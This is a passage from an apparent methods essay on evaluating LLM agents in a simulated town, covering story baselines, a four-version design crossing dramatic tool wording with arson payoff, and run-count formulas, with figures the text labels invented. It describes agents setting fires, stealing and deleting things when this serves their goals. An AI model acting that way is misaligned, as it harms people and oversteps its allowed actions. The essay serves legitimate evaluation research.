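The experimenter gives a fresh copy of the model the full opening prompt, including the rules and the cast, and asks for a plain log of the next fifteen days in the town's own format, because a model asked for a story may add drama to please the reader. After collecting perhaps 50 logs, the experimenter counts the fires, thefts, romances and deletions in the same way as in the simulation. The experimenter also compares the order of events and the choice of victims, since nearly any story about a troubled town will include some crime.

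The most similar published control is a forecast that Schulz and Scheuber designed for experiments that describe language models in psychiatric terms. In one such experiment, GPT-4 scored as more anxious on a questionnaire after reading about a traumatic event, and less anxious after a relaxation text. Schulz and Scheuber asked models from three other companies what a person would score after reading the same texts. All three predicted the direction and size of both changes, but not the score in each condition. The experiment therefore can't distinguish an anxiety-like state from a continuation of the text. None of the 43 studies they reviewed included such a forecast.

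They deliberately avoided asking a copy of the model under test to predict its behavior. If the copy predicts correctly, it may just be giving the same answer in another form, and if it predicts wrongly, models may simply be poor at predicting themselves. This is a good objection, but a story baseline needs the same model because its purpose is to find out what that model writes when nothing is at stake. The solution is to ask other companies' models too. If all of them write the arson, it is probably a common plot, but if only the tested model does, the arson may reflect a tendency of its own that appears in both its fiction and its actions.

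A match with the baseline does not prove that the agents had no goals, since a model may correctly predict what a character with goals would do. The baseline is more useful when the payoff changes. The invented figures below show how often at least one fire occurs.

| | Arson pays | Arson pays nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Written logs | 80% | 75% |
| Simulated towns | 85% | 20% |

The left-hand column alone would look like a story the model could have written in a single response. In the right-hand column, agents depart from that story when a fire would gain them nothing. Story completion can't easily explain this, because a pointless fire is evidently a good next event in a story written by the model.

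A mismatch is harder to interpret because ten agents responding to one another for two weeks may produce a different story from the one a single author would plan. The experimenter could reduce this problem by stopping the simulation every few days, asking for a new predicted log from that point, and checking how far ahead the predictions match the simulation.

### Arson with and without a payoff

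An experimenter can measure the story and payoff effects together by running four versions of the town. The arson tool has either its original dramatic description or a neutral one, and a fire either restores the arsonist's Influence or earns nothing. The sentence about Influence must be the same in both descriptions, and everything else stays fixed. The table shows invented averages, in fires per run.

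| | Fire restores Influence | Fire earns nothing | Payoff effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic description | 60 | 20 | 40 |
| Neutral description | 16 | 10 | 6 |
| Story effect | 44 | 10 | |

The main effect of the story is its average effect across the two payoffs, (44 + 10) ÷ 2 = 27 fires. The main effect of the payoff, averaged the same way, is (40 + 6) ÷ 2 = 23 fires. The interaction is how much the story's effect changes with the payoff, 44 − 10 = 34 fires. Calculating how much the payoff's effect changes with the story gives the same result, 40 − 6 = 34.

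The two main effects suggest that story and payoff matter about equally, but the interaction between them is larger than either effect. This pattern suggests a character with goals, as in the heist example.

The share of extra fires attributed to genre depends on whether the dramatic wording or the payoff is removed first. The most dramatic version has 50 more fires than the plainest one. Removing the dramatic wording first eliminates 44 of them, which attributes 88% to genre. Removing the payoff first eliminates 40, which leaves only 10, or 20%, for the wording. Neither order is more correct, because 10 of the extra fires need only the dramatic wording, 6 need only the payoff and 34 need both, and there is no right way to divide those 34 between the two causes.

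A percentage for the wording's share of the extra fires is meaningful only when the effects of wording and reward add up. If the four averages were 60, 40, 30 and 10, the wording would account for 30 of the 50 extra fires, or 60%, whichever factor was changed first. That percentage would apply only to these two descriptions and this reward. For example, doubling the Influence from a fire could lower the wording's share without changing how strongly agents respond to the wording.

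### How many towns to run

The unit of observation in this experiment is the run, because agents in the same town share a history. A standard formula shows how much this matters:

independent observations per run = agents ÷ (1 + (agents − 1) × correlation)

If the correlation between agents in the same town is 0.5, ten agents from that town provide about as much evidence as 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5), or 1.8, independent agents. Counting them as ten independent agents would overstate the evidence, and counting each of their thousands of actions as a separate observation would overstate it even more.

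The number of runs depends on how much towns vary by chance. For a comparison of two versions, a common rule is:

runs per version ≈ 16 × variance ÷ (difference to detect)²

For about an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of runs needed per version is roughly 16 times the variance between runs, divided by the square of the difference. If total crimes have a standard deviation of 150 between runs of the same version, detecting a difference of 200 crimes takes 16 × 150² ÷ 200² = 9 runs per version. Ten would be safer, because the rule slightly underestimates the number needed when samples are small. Detecting a difference of 100 crimes would take 36 runs per version.

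The four-version design is efficient for main effects because each run counts toward both comparisons. Detecting a main effect of 200 crimes takes roughly five runs of each version, or 20 in all. Detecting an interaction of the same size takes about 18 runs of each version, or 72 in all, because the interaction combines four averages and is noisier. These run counts assume an invented standard deviation, but a few pilot runs would give a real one.

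Shorter runs would save money, and Akkil and colleagues report that their towns diverged within the first week. Copying one town at a dramatic moment and changing the tool text in half the copies costs even less, but the result applies only to towns with that history.

The experimenter should also choose the main measure in advance. Akkil and colleagues scored their towns on eleven indicators. If eleven measures are independent and there are no real differences, the chance that at least one appears significant at the 5% level is 43% (1 − 0.95¹¹). Total crimes can mislead because agents who all die by the fourth day have little time to commit any. Crimes per living agent per day would be a fairer measure, with survival reported alongside it.

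### Neutral words and real stories

The strongest criticism of neutral wording is that it changes what the model understands about an action's consequences, so the payoffs change along with the story. "Close the building for four hours" doesn't suggest burned belongings or injured neighbors. An agent that avoids harming people might close buildings freely but never set fire to one, so the neutral wording would increase the behavior. An agent might also not recognize closing the town hall as an attack.

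Careful design can reduce this problem but not remove it. The neutral description should state who gets hurt and what they lose. The experimenter can ask copies of the agents, outside the simulation, what the tool does and who would suffer from it, and discard any description that gets different answers. Several dramatic and several neutral descriptions are better than one of each, since one odd phrase could otherwise produce the whole effect. The most informative comparison may be the smallest one, which keeps the word "arson" and deletes only the clause about revenge and chaos, so that both versions describe the same crime with the same victims.

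Another objection is that deployed agents will meet stories too. Real inboxes contain feuds, affairs and plans to replace the software, so an agent that behaves well only in flat administrative language isn't safe to put in an office. This is a good reason to report all four versions of the town instead of treating the neutral ones as the true result. But a virtual town designed to create moral dilemmas can't show how often an agent would misbehave at work, even with controls. To estimate that, researchers should test the agent with the kinds of stories that real workplaces produce, in realistic proportions.

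The controls are still useful because they help a developer choose a remedy. If agents set fires only when a tool description contains a certain sentence, deleting that sentence may be enough for that product, though the model could respond the same way to a similar sentence in a customer's email. If agents burn buildings whenever doing so helps them reach a goal, in every setting, rewording the description will not help, and the developer has to change what a fire achieves or remove the tool.
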